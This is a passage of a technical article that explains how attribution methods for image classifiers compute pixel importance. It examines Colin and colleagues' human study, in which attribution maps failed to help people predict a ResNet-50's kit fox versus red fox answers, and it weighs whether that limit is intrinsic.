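# Fundamental limits of post-hoc explanations of neural network decisions

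## Attribution methods and the meaning of an intrinsic limit

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "red fox" or "goldfish". Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training on labelled examples. Researchers often take those examples from ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. For example, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) trained a network on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures in 1,000 classes.

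Nobody can tell from inspecting a neural network's weights why it labeled one particular photograph "red fox". A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's decision, produced after training by a separate procedure that doesn't change the model. For images, this is usually a heatmap. An attribution method gives each part of an image, such as each pixel, a number for its importance to the output, and the heatmap of those numbers is called an attribution map. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network that analyzes medical images, where a map could show the doctor which part of the image led to the recommendation.

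In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether such maps help people understand a model. Participants studied an image classifier using attribution maps and then predicted its answers. The maps helped on two tasks but not on a third, which used ImageNet photographs of foxes, and the researchers asked whether they had met "an intrinsic limitation" of these methods. They suspected that a map shows which part of the image mattered but not what visual property of that part mattered. For example, a map can highlight a fox's ear without showing whether its point or its breadth affected the classifier's answer.

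If the limit is intrinsic, anyone who has to check a classifier needs another kind of explanation, because better heatmaps will not help. If it is incidental, it makes sense to keep improving the heatmaps, or to change the model or how people use the heatmaps. Determining which kind of limit it is requires knowing what the methods compute.

### How the methods compute importance

Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ be the image, with one number per pixel (three for a colour pixel). A classifier computes a score $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$ and returns the class with the highest score, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, write as

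$$\mathrm{class}(x) = \operatorname{argmax}_c S_c(x).$$

Below, $f(x)$ is the score of the class being explained, and $\Phi_i$ is the importance a method assigns to part $i$ of the image.

Saliency is the oldest and simplest of the gradient methods here. Simonyan and colleagues began with a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the size of the weight $w_i$ plainly measures how much pixel $i$ counts. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the gradient, the list of partial derivatives of the score:

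$$\Phi_i = \left| \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

Saliency measures how sensitive the score is to a very small change in pixel $i$. For a colour image, the method computes one value for each of the pixel's three colour channels and keeps the largest.

Gradient times Input, which Shrikumar and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, describe, multiplies the gradient by the pixel's own value:

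$$\Phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value estimates, from the slope alone, how far the score would fall if the pixel went to zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a pixel whose value is already zero therefore always gets zero importance. If zero encodes black, a black ball on a white background is never highlighted, even when the classifier has recognised the ball.

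SmoothGrad deals with the speckle in gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues observed that the partial derivatives can jump about between two images that no human could tell apart, so they average the gradient over $m$ copies of the image with random noise $\varepsilon_k$ added:

$$\Phi_i = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

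SmoothGrad averages the sensitivity to pixel $i$ over noisy copies of the image, so it measures the typical sensitivity near the image, whereas Saliency measures the sensitivity only at the image itself. In the SmoothGrad experiments, noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range usually worked well, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

Averaging nearby gradients does nothing for a score that has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the trouble with a network of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but it is already flat from $x = 1$ onwards, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero and the only variable in the model seems to count for nothing. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a reference input $x'$, the input with which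 the method compares the image (often an all-black picture). It adds up the gradients along the straight line from one to the other:

$$\Phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

This gives each pixel a share of the difference $f(x) - f(x')$ between the score of the image and the score of the reference input. The shares add up to this difference, a property called completeness. In the one-variable example, with $x' = 0$, the variable now gets the full difference of 1.

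Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of an image and watched the classifier's output:

$$\Phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with patch } i \text{ blanked out})$$

The importance of a patch is the drop in score when it disappears.

Grad-CAM, by contrast, reaches inside the network. A convolutional network passes an image through layers of small pattern detectors, and each detector $k$ produces a grid of numbers, its feature map $A^k$, that records how strongly the detector responds at each place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last such layer, average the gradient of the score over the $Z$ cells of each grid to get a weight $a_k$ for the detector, and add the grids together:

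$$a_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad \Phi = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k a_k A^k \Big)$$

The map highlights places where detectors that raise the score are active. It has only 14 by 14 cells in two networks that were standard at the time, and the software stretches it to cover the whole photograph.

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, treats the network as a black box. It cuts the image into superpixels (connected patches of similar pixels), greys out random selections of them, and records the network's output for every altered copy $z$. Then it fits a simple linear model $g$ to those outputs:

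$$\min_{g} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The list $z'$ has a one for each patch kept and a zero for each patch greyed out, $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies close to the original, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. The fitted model's coefficients are the patch importances, so LIME replaces the network near one image with a weighted list of patches.

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Let $v(S)$ be the average output of the model when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define

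$$\Phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \,\big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

A feature's importance is the change in the model's output when that feature is added to the known features, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a given definition of a missing feature, this is the only additive division that meets three conditions they find desirable. But that definition has to be chosen. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, note that the usual software fills in missing features from a reference distribution without regard to the known ones, whereas the original definition takes them into account.

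### A worked example with three features

Take the model

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = \min(x_1, x_2) + 2x_3$$

with input $(1, 3, 1)$ and reference input $(0, 0, 0)$. The output is 3 at the input and 0 at the reference. (The first term, with these values, is an example of Sundararajan and colleagues; the third feature is an addition.)

Integrated Gradients integrates the partial derivatives along the line between the two points. Each point on this line has the form $(\alpha, 3\alpha, \alpha)$, and since $\alpha$ is smaller than $3\alpha$, the minimum is always the first feature. The partial derivatives are therefore 1, 0 and 2 along the whole line, and so are their integrals over $\alpha$. Multiplying these by the changes in the three features, which are 1, 3 and 1, gives importances of 1, 0 and 2. They add up to 3, as completeness requires.

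Other methods divide the credit differently on the same model and input.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Gradient times Input | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| SHAP (same reference input) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Occlusion (resetting to 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

All five rows are arithmetically correct. Lowering $x_2$ from 3 to 2.9 doesn't change the output, so Saliency assigns it 0. Resetting $x_2$ to 0 lowers the output by 1, so Occlusion assigns it 1. SHAP splits that 1 evenly between $x_1$ and $x_2$ because neither raises the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues compare their own result with the even split and concede that a preference for either seems somewhat subjective.

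### Faithfulness and simulatability

Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what the model actually relies on. It is hard to measure because nobody has an independent list of the model's reasons to check against. The most common substitute is the Deletion score, which *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed. To compute it, one removes pixels from the image, starting with those the explanation ranks most important, plots the class probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and takes the area under the curve. If the explanation ranks the pixels that matter first, the probability drops sharply early on and the area is small, so a lower score is better.

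The toy model illustrates the Deletion score, with its raw output in place of a probability. Removing $x_3$, then $x_1$, then $x_2$ takes the output from 3 to 1 to 0 to 0, and the area under the curve is about 0.83. The reverse order takes it from 3 to 2 to 2 to 0, for an area of about 1.83. All five methods in the table rank $x_3$ first, and once $x_3$ is removed, the order of the other two doesn't affect the area, so every method scores 0.83. The score tests the ranking of the parts but misses much else, including the methods' disagreement about whether $x_2$ has any importance.

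The score also depends on how pixels are removed. Before it had its present name, Sundararajan and colleagues warned that an image with missing pixels may look like nothing in the training data, and that the output may drop for that reason alone. Colin and colleagues also cite the objection that a removal test favours methods that internally use the same reference input as the test.

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output after studying the model. Colin and colleagues motivate it with the linear classifier, which people consider easy to understand because they can work out in their heads what it will do with a new case. In an experiment, participants study images together with the model's outputs and explanations, and then predict its outputs on new images. A control group does the same without explanations, and the difference between the groups shows how much the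 explanations helped. Colin and colleagues remove the explanations during the test because participants could otherwise predict perfectly from a map that merely encoded the model's answer, without learning anything about the model.

An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. A printout of all the weights is perfectly faithful, but no reader could use it to predict a label. An explanation that cites pointed ears is easy to apply, but it may not describe how the model makes its decision.

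### What makes a limit intrinsic

It makes little sense to say that attribution maps have a limit without specifying the question they are meant to answer. In the toy model, the zero for $x_2$ is right for small changes but badly misleading for someone who wants to know what happens if $x_2$ is removed. For this reason, Bilodeau and colleagues, whose theorems concern what certain attribution scores can reveal, insist on a concrete task, such as determining whether raising a loan applicant's credit score would raise the predicted chance of approval.

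An impossibility result must also specify the class of models it covers. For a linear model with independent features, SHAP reduces to $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, the weight times the feature's distance from its average. Anyone who knows the averages can therefore recover the weight of every feature that differs from its average. Bilodeau and colleagues accordingly say that no impossibility result can hold for all models.

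A limit is intrinsic to a family of methods if no method in that family could overcome it for a stated question, class of models and kind of user. It is incidental if a better method in the same family, or a different model, user or test, would remove it. Whether a limit is intrinsic depends largely on how the family is defined, because limits can lie at different levels.

At the lowest level, a limit belongs to a single method. Saliency misses a feature whose effect has levelled off, but Integrated Gradients, another attribution method, detects it, so this limit is not intrinsic to attribution maps as a whole.

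At the next level up, the limits apply to every map that gives one number per part of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues give the clear example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tint is everywhere, so no list of present or absent patches can express it, whichever algorithm assigns the weights. The suspicion about the fox's ear also belongs at this level, but it is less clear where the limit lies in that case. Selvaraju and colleagues had already noticed that a Grad-CAM map locates a cat without making clear why the network classifies it as a "tiger cat". They attributed this to low resolution and combined the map with a finer one that brought out the stripes. On their view, a sharper map can show some of what the network responds to, as well as where it is. Colin and colleagues doubt that this works when two classes have the same part in the same place and differ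 in its shape.

The definition of an attribution method also needs a rule about how people read the numbers. Bilodeau and colleagues define an attribution method as any function that takes a model, a reference distribution and an input and returns a number for each feature. This definition is broad enough to include a method that arranges its bright pixels to spell the words "pointed ears". Such a map would convey what the model responded to, but it would do so as writing. A claim that maps cannot convey this information therefore has to be limited to maps whose numbers stand for importance and whose users read them that way.

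The highest level covers all post-hoc explanations, including concept-based explanations, which describe a decision in terms of recurring visual patterns found in the model's internal activity. Faithfulness alone sets no limit at this level, since a full copy of the model is trivially faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues remark that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. Any limit must therefore come from requiring the explanation to be short or simple enough for a person to use. A proof about SHAP does not establish such a limit for all post-hoc explanations. If concept-based explanations succeeded where maps had failed, with everything else held equal, the problem would be with the maps.

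### Incidental causes that can look like an intrinsic limit

When people learn nothing about a classifier from attribution maps, the cause may be the attribution method, its settings, or the way the software draws the map. Smilkov and colleagues found that a heatmap can come out almost entirely black if the software does not cap a few extreme values. Four other possible causes are unrelated to the quality of the map.

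An attribution map may be hard to understand because of the model rather than the attribution method. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) considers two hypotheses, that vision models need to reason more like humans and that attribution maps reveal too little because they show only where the important regions are. Under the first, a map could be entirely accurate and still baffle people because the network relies on scattered specks of the image. Smilkov and colleagues, who set out to smooth these specks away, acknowledged this possibility and said that one cannot know in advance whether the noise reflects how the network works or is an artefact of the gradient.

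The usefulness of a highlighted region also depends on which classes are being compared. A highlighted region is probably enough to tell a fire engine from a banana. But kit foxes and red foxes share every body part, so a highlighted ear is compatible with either answer. This cause of failure is harder to classify as incidental or intrinsic than the others. It is incidental for classifiers in general, because changing the pair would remove the failure, but someone who asks specifically about look-alike classes could still face an intrinsic limit.

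Ribeiro and colleagues observe that what counts as interpretable also depends on the audience, and Colin and colleagues list as one limitation of their approach that it ignores how much a participant knows about machine learning. Knowledge of the subject could matter just as much. A zoologist who sees the ear highlighted may already know how the ears of the two species differ, and could fill in from memory what the highlighting doesn't show about the ear.

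Finally, the test itself can cause a failure. People who see only a few examples may have too little to learn from, whatever explanation they are given. Automatic tests have their own biases, which appear when Deletion is compared with its reverse, Insertion. Insertion starts from a blank image and adds the most important pixels first. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) explain in *Making Sense of Dependence* that Deletion rewards maps that pick out a few regions sharply, while Insertion rewards maps that spread importance more widely, so a method can score well on one and poorly on the other even when the model and the map stay the same.

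## The human experiment in which attribution maps failed on ImageNet

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for money, and paid each of them $1.40 for five to eight minutes' work. Each participant studied one image classifier and then tried to predict which of two labels it would give to new pictures. The experiment had three such tasks, each representing a different reason someone might want an explanation.

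In the first task, Husky vs. Wolf, participants had to find a bias in the classifier, which had learned from a lopsided set of photographs to tell the two animals apart by the background, snow or grass. In the second, Leaves, they had to learn a skill they lacked from a classifier that sorted leaves into two plant families, Betulaceae (birches and their relatives) and Celastraceae (spindle trees and their relatives). The researchers picked families that cannot be told apart by leaf shape, so participants needed finer features such as the veins or the edge.

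The third was the fox task, which was about understanding a classifier's mistakes. Participants had to predict whether a widely used network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, would answer "kit fox" or "red fox". The researchers had reason to expect that attribution maps might not help, since Shen and Huang had already found them unhelpful on ImageNet.

### How the experiment worked

Each task had eight groups of about 30 people, and nobody belonged to more than one group. Six groups saw attribution maps, each from a different method: Saliency, Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Occlusion or Grad-CAM. The no-explanation group saw only the images and the classifier's answers. The control group saw maps that ignore the classifier and mark the parts of an image that tend to draw people's attention. Without this group, better results with the attribution maps might only mean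 that people try harder when an image comes with a heatmap.

Participants completed three sessions. In each one, they studied five images with the classifier's answers, and with attribution maps if their group had them, then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without maps. They could look back at the five studied images while predicting, so they didn't have to rely on memory.

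The researchers excluded anyone who made a mistake in a practice round with pictures of cats, got a question about the instructions wrong, or missed a "catch" question, which repeated a training image whose answer was still available on the screen. About 720 of the 1,150 participants remained, or about 240 per task. The failure on foxes is therefore unlikely to be due to people who weren't paying attention or couldn't read a heatmap.

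To score a method, Colin and colleagues divide the accuracy of the people who trained with its maps by the accuracy of the no-explanation group:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's label, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has studied $K$ images with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has studied the same images without explanations. The overall Utility score is the area under the curve of these ratios, which for the published figures equals their average over the three sessions. A score of 1 means the maps made no difference.

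Because Utility is a ratio, its highest possible value depends on how well people do without help. On Leaves, the no-explanation group was right 75 per cent of the time, so perfect prediction would have scored only about 1.33, compared with about 1.67 on the foxes. Comparing Utility between tasks can therefore mislead, and it helps to look at the accuracies as well.

### Why half the fox pictures were classifier errors

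Someone who knows foxes could do well on a test like this without learning anything about the classifier. If the classifier were right 90 per cent of the time, naming the fox correctly would predict its answer 90 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore chose the images so that the classifier was right on half of them. Naming the fox correctly then predicts the classifier's answer 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. This required two classes that the network often confuses, and Fel explains that kit fox and red fox met this requirement. The researchers made no such correction for the leaves, because they didn't expect Mechanical Turk workers to be botanists.

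If the balancing leaves the classifier wrong on half the pictures of each species, knowing the species gives no clue to its answer, and neither does any feature that perfectly separates the species. Pointed ears, for example, would be useless for predicting the classifier's answers on these pictures even if they always meant "kit fox" in nature. Participants had to find whatever was causing the network's errors, which is probably harder to notice than a difference between two animals.

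### Results on the three tasks

The table gives each group's accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three sessions, with the Utility score in brackets.

| Group | Husky vs. Wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6 (1.00) | 75.2 (1.00) | 59.9 (1.00) |
| Control map | 58.6 (0.95) | 76.7 (1.02) | 56.1 (0.94) |
| Saliency | 65.6 (1.06) | 84.8 (1.13) | 60.0 (1.00) |
| Gradient times Input | 65.7 (1.06) | 79.6 (1.05) | 56.7 (0.95) |
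| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 (1.15) | 83.4 (1.11) | 58.7 (0.98) |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 (1.20) | 85.0 (1.13) | 55.6 (0.93) |
| Occlusion | 74.9 (1.22) | 82.6 (1.10) | 55.4 (0.92) |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 (1.34) | 82.6 (1.10) | 53.7 (0.90) |

On Husky vs. Wolf, Grad-CAM raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. The groups differed by more than chance would explain (analysis of variance, F(7,234) = 9.19, p < .001). In follow-up comparisons, the Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad groups did significantly better than the no-explanation group.

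The effect on Leaves was smaller but also clear (F(7,232) = 4.29, p < .001). Only three methods helped significantly. Saliency and SmoothGrad each added almost 10 points, and Integrated Gradients added about 8. SmoothGrad is the only method that helped significantly on both tasks, and Colin and colleagues call it the most useful of the six.

Saliency tied with Gradient times Input for worst on the huskies, but tied for first on the leaves. The researchers think the difference depends on the size of the feature the classifier uses. A Saliency map breaks a large region such as a snowy background into scattered specks, which makes the region hard for people to recognise. Leaf veins are already thin, so the specks do little harm. Grad-CAM's coarse grid picks out a background well but blurs a vein. These limits are incidental, since choosing another attribution method removes them.

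On the fox images, no method beat the no-explanation group, and the differences between the eight groups were not significant (F(7,233) = 1.26). Chance would produce an F this large about one time in four if the groups did not differ. Saliency scored level with no explanation, and the other five methods scored lower. Participants averaged 56.7 per cent accuracy with the six real maps and 56.1 per cent with the control map, which contains no information about the classifier.

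Colin and colleagues suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, because the control group did worse than the no-explanation group. The evidence is thin, since the control group was three or four points behind on two tasks and slightly ahead on the third.

The no-explanation group also did not improve with practice on the foxes. Its accuracy was 58.8 per cent in the first session, 62.2 in the second and 58.8 in the third. On Leaves, the same group improved from 70.1 to 78.6 per cent. People seem to have learned something about the leaf classifier from 10 further examples, but almost nothing about the fox classifier. They did not rush the fox task either. Those with Grad-CAM or Occlusion maps spent about 270 seconds on it, longer than any other group with real maps, and had the two lowest accuracies.

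### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

A non-significant result doesn't show that the maps had no effect, only that any effect was too small for this experiment to detect. How small can be estimated from the published figures. Thirty people with 21 answers each make 630 answers per group. If each answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference between two groups is

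$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{630} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{630}} \approx 0.0276$$

A 95 per cent interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side, which is about 5.4 percentage points.

However, answers from the same person are not independent. Someone who has found a useful clue will apply it to many pictures, so 30 people with 21 answers each provide less information than 630 people with one answer each. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers from the same person, the interval widens by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 20\rho}$. A correlation of only 0.05 would widen it to about 7.7 points.

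The F statistic compares the variation between the groups' averages with the variation between people in the same group, so it gives a rough idea of how strong this clustering was. If the test used one average score per person, an F of 1.26 and the averages in the table imply that individual scores within a group had a standard deviation of about 11 points. The interval then comes to about 5.7 points, so clustering made little difference.

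With only 21 answers per participant, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of nearly 11 points at this level of accuracy. The spread in scores therefore gives little sign that some people understood the fox classifier while others in their group didn't. For Husky vs. Wolf, the estimated standard deviation is about 14 points, compared with about 10 from luck alone, so some people probably spotted the background rule and others missed it.

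For Saliency, the observed gain on the foxes was 0.1 points, and the interval runs from a loss of about 5.6 points to a gain of about 5.8. That excludes a benefit as large as the 10 points Saliency gave on Leaves, but not a benefit of four or five points. For Grad-CAM, the interval lies entirely below zero, from about −12 to −0.6. This doesn't establish that Grad-CAM did harm, because it was the worst of six methods, and the worst of six will often look bad by chance.

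The experiment was also less able to detect a single good method than these intervals suggest. The researchers' follow-up test corrects for the many possible comparisons between eight groups, and for the foxes it would have required a difference of about 9 points. It would have detected a real benefit as large as the one on Leaves only somewhat more than half the time.

Pooling the methods gives a more precise estimate. The six groups with real maps averaged 3.2 points below the no-explanation group, with an interval from about −7.6 to +1.1 for the difference. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these six methods, taken together, gave no substantial help on these foxes, but weaker evidence about any one of them. All of these intervals account for variation among people but not among pictures, and each person was tested on only 21 foxes.

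### Faithfulness and visual complexity

Colin and colleagues considered three explanations for the failure. The first was that the maps were unfaithful on ImageNet and gave people a wrong account of the classifier. To check, they computed the Deletion score, a measure of faithfulness, for every method on every task and compared it with Utility. Faithfulness on the foxes was not unusually low. On the two tasks where maps helped, some of the methods with the best faithfulness scores were the least useful to people. Two other automatic measures, Insertion and μFidelity, did not predict usefulness any better.

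This counts against the first explanation only as far as the scores measure faithfulness, which is doubtful for Deletion because images with missing pixels look so unlike the training data. A set of maps could score normally and still misrepresent why the network classified an image as "red fox". The comparison does show that nobody could have predicted the fox result from the scores researchers usually report.

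The second explanation was that the maps were too complex to understand. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, would be the ideal measure, but no general procedure can compute it. The researchers instead used the size of each map after JPEG compression, since simple pictures compress to smaller files than busy ones. Simpler maps helped more on Husky vs. Wolf, but the pattern on Leaves was unclear. The maps for the foxes were not significantly more complex than those for the other tasks, so complexity can't explain why the maps failed only on the foxes. The researchers acknowledge that file size is a crude measure of how hard a picture is to understand.

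### The conjecture that maps show where but not what

The researchers favour the third explanation. They suspect that maps show where the important part of an image is, but not what visual property mattered there. Location is enough if the highlighted places contain different things in each class, so a person who sees snow highlighted in one picture and grass in another can guess the rule. But it may not be enough when both classes have the same part there, as the two foxes do. If this explanation is right, more faithful or cleaner maps won't solve the problem.

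In the paper, Colin and colleagues only ask whether the limit is intrinsic. In the summary that accompanies the software, they argue more firmly that the challenge "cannot be overcome by attribution methods alone". Fel then develops CRAFT, a concept-based method meant to supply the missing information.

A weakness of the argument is that people see the map alongside the picture, and they see many pictures. Someone who notices that the maps repeatedly highlight the ears can compare the ears in the "kit fox" and "red fox" pictures and look for the difference. "Where" information can thus lead to "what" information by narrowing the search. The conjecture must therefore be that the narrowing is not enough, either because the difference is too subtle to see or because there are too many candidates.

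The Leaves task is a good test of this, and its results go against the strong version of the conjecture. Leaves of both families have veins and edges in roughly the same places, and the researchers had deliberately ruled out overall shape as a clue. A map that highlights the edge of a leaf doesn't show whether its teeth are fine or coarse, yet people with Saliency maps were right almost 10 percentage points more often than people without maps. Presumably they looked at the highlighted areas and judged the teeth themselves. So a map with little "what" information can still be useful, even for classes that share their parts.

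### The evidence from perceptual similarity

To support the third explanation, the researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes look. They cut out patches from pictures of each class at the locations that a method ranked most important, and compared them with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). LPIPS uses a neural network's internal activity to estimate how different two patches would look to a person. They report one minus the LPIPS distance, so a higher score means that the patches are more similar.

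| Method | Husky vs. Wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.304 | 0.334 | 0.378 |
| Gradient times Input | 0.309 | 0.440 | 0.378 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.292 | 0.411 | 0.388 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.285 | 0.286 | 0.384 |
| Occlusion | 0.282 | 0.277 | 0.410 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.241 | 0.312 | 0.380 |

Across the 18 combinations of method and task, the similarity of the highlighted regions has a correlation of about −0.75 with Utility, so the maps tended to help less when the regions were more alike. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps might stop being useful above a certain level of similarity, however faithful or simple they are.

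The table contains a counterexample to such a threshold. Integrated Gradients was one of the three methods that helped significantly on Leaves, yet its similarity there is 0.411, higher than any of the six scores for the foxes. If there is a threshold, either it differs between leaves and foxes, or LPIPS doesn't measure the kind of similarity that makes the task hard.

About three quarters of the association between similarity and Utility comes from differences between the three tasks' averages, so the correlation also rests largely on three data points. The average similarity rises from 0.29 for the huskies to 0.34 for the leaves and 0.39 for the foxes, while the average Utility falls from 1.17 to 1.10 to 0.95. But the tasks also differ in many other ways. The husky classifier had a simple rule that came from a biased training set, while the fox classifier was a general-purpose network trained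 on 1,000 classes. The fox pictures, unlike the leaf pictures, were chosen to include many errors. Any property that puts the three tasks in this order, such as how complicated the classifier's rule is, would correlate with Utility in the same way.

Comparing methods within a single task avoids this problem, because the classifier and the pictures stay the same. The correlation is about −0.97 for the huskies, though it comes from only six methods. It is about −0.6 for the leaves and −0.3 for the foxes, where no method worked and there was little usefulness to predict.

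Even the husky result can be interpreted differently. The classifier uses the background, which is also where the pictures of the two classes differ most. A map that correctly highlights the background will therefore produce less similar patches than one that spreads its highlights over the animals, and it will help people more because it is correct. Low similarity may here mean that the map highlights the right place, which is "where" information.

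The most direct test would keep the classifier and the pictures fixed and tell some participants the missing property as well as its location. No group in this experiment received an explanation known to contain the fox classifier's rule, so the results don't show whether any explanation would have let people learn to predict the classifier from 15 examples.

### One pair of classes and one network

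The experiment used only one of the almost 500,000 possible pairs of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The pair was atypical because the researchers needed classes that the network often confuses. They also tested only one network. Fel notes that models with the same accuracy may differ in how easy they are to predict, so another network might have separated the same two fox classes by a rule that people could learn from its maps.

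Most of the "kit fox" images in ImageNet's validation set, the part reserved for testing models, are also mislabelled. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, had experts check the labels of all the wild animals in this set and found that 46 of the 50 "kit fox" images (92 per cent) were wrong. Only three of the 269 wild-animal classes had a higher error rate. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) found similar errors in the "black-footed ferret" class, where just one picture showed the right species and 80 per cent showed domestic ferrets.

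The Utility score doesn't depend on the labels, because participants only have to predict the classifier's output, but the balancing of right and wrong classifications does. If a red fox is labelled "kit fox" and the network classifies it as a red fox, this counts as an error although the network is right. A participant who recognised the animal would then predict the output correctly, even though the balancing was meant to make knowledge of foxes no help. With labels this poor, it is uncertain how well the balancing controlled for what participants already knew.

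The labels may have affected the classifier even more. Luccioni and Rolnick checked validation images, but if the training images have similar errors, the network learned to separate the fox pictures as people without expertise had sorted them, rather than by species. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), correcting ImageNet's labels raised the scores of networks trained directly on the original labels less than the scores of models that combine images and language. This suggests that the directly trained networks follow the original labels more closely, including their mistakes.

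A rule learned this way might have nothing to do with ears. It could depend on the fox's pose, the setting or many weak clues at once. Attribution maps would then fail because the classifier has no simple rule to discover, and a verbal description of what mattered in each picture might fail too. That would limit explanations of this classifier, but it would provide little evidence about attribution maps for a network trained on cleaner labels.

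### Whether a map of one decision should teach a general rule

One can also object that the test is too demanding, because an attribution map explains only one decision. On this view, maps can be entirely right about 15 pictures without enabling people to predict the model's decision on the sixteenth. That would not make the maps a failure, just as an account of one car crash can be correct without predicting the next.

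Colin and colleagues reply by citing a large body of work in psychology which holds that explanations serve to support learning and generalisation. On this view, an explanation is useful if it helps a person find rules that apply to new cases. Looking for a bias, learning a new strategy and anticipating failures, the three uses they consider, all require knowing how the classifier behaves in general. A map that is correct about one picture isn't useful for any of these purposes if it doesn't help people understand how the classifier treats other pictures.

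For those purposes the reply is convincing, and the first two tasks show that people can learn a rule from maps of single decisions. But the reply doesn't cover everyone who uses a map. A doctor who wants to know why a program flagged a particular scan may not be interested in predicting its answers for other patients. For that doctor, the relevant test would be whether the map helps identify what change to the scan would have changed the answer, and a map could pass that test even if it failed the fox task.

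The objection also suggests another reason why the foxes were so difficult. People can infer a rule from maps of single decisions only if the classifier relies on the same evidence from picture to picture. The husky classifier relied on the background nearly every time. If the fox classifier relied on the muzzle in one picture, the fur in the next and the grass in a third, then people would learn 15 separate facts from 15 accurate maps. Adding "what" information to each map would make the facts more detailed, but people would still have no rule to apply to a new fox.

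## Other studies of whether attribution maps help people

The fox task used one network and one pair of classes, so it matters whether other researchers got the same result with other pictures and tasks. Some asked participants to guess a classifier's answer, as Colin and colleagues did. Others showed participants the answer and asked whether it was right, and a few asked which cue the classifier relied on.

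Judging whether a classifier's label is correct takes different knowledge from predicting which label it will give. Someone who knows birds can reject a wrong label without knowing anything about the classifier. Even after noticing that a classifier relies on snow, a person may be unable to predict its answer for a husky on a partly snow-covered lawn. An attribution map may therefore help with one task but not the other.

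### Guessing the classifier's answer

In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) showed Mechanical Turk workers photographs that an ImageNet classifier had misclassified. The workers saw the correct label and had to pick the classifier's wrong answer from five options, four of them random ImageNet labels. Some workers also saw five attribution maps of each photograph. One came from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad and three from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small part of the image that is enough to preserve the classifier's output.

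The maps made people worse at guessing. In the first experiment, accuracy was 81 per cent without maps and 73 per cent with them. But the two conditions used different photographs, and most of the workers took part in both. Shen and Huang therefore ran a second experiment in which separate groups of workers saw the same 200 new photographs. Accuracy was 73 per cent without maps and 63 per cent with them. Altogether, 150 workers gave 3,800 answers.

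Shen and Huang also sorted the photographs by the likely cause of the classifier's error. The table shows the workers' percentage accuracy in the second experiment.

| Likely cause of the error | Photographs | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier used only part of the object | 44 | 52 | 57 |
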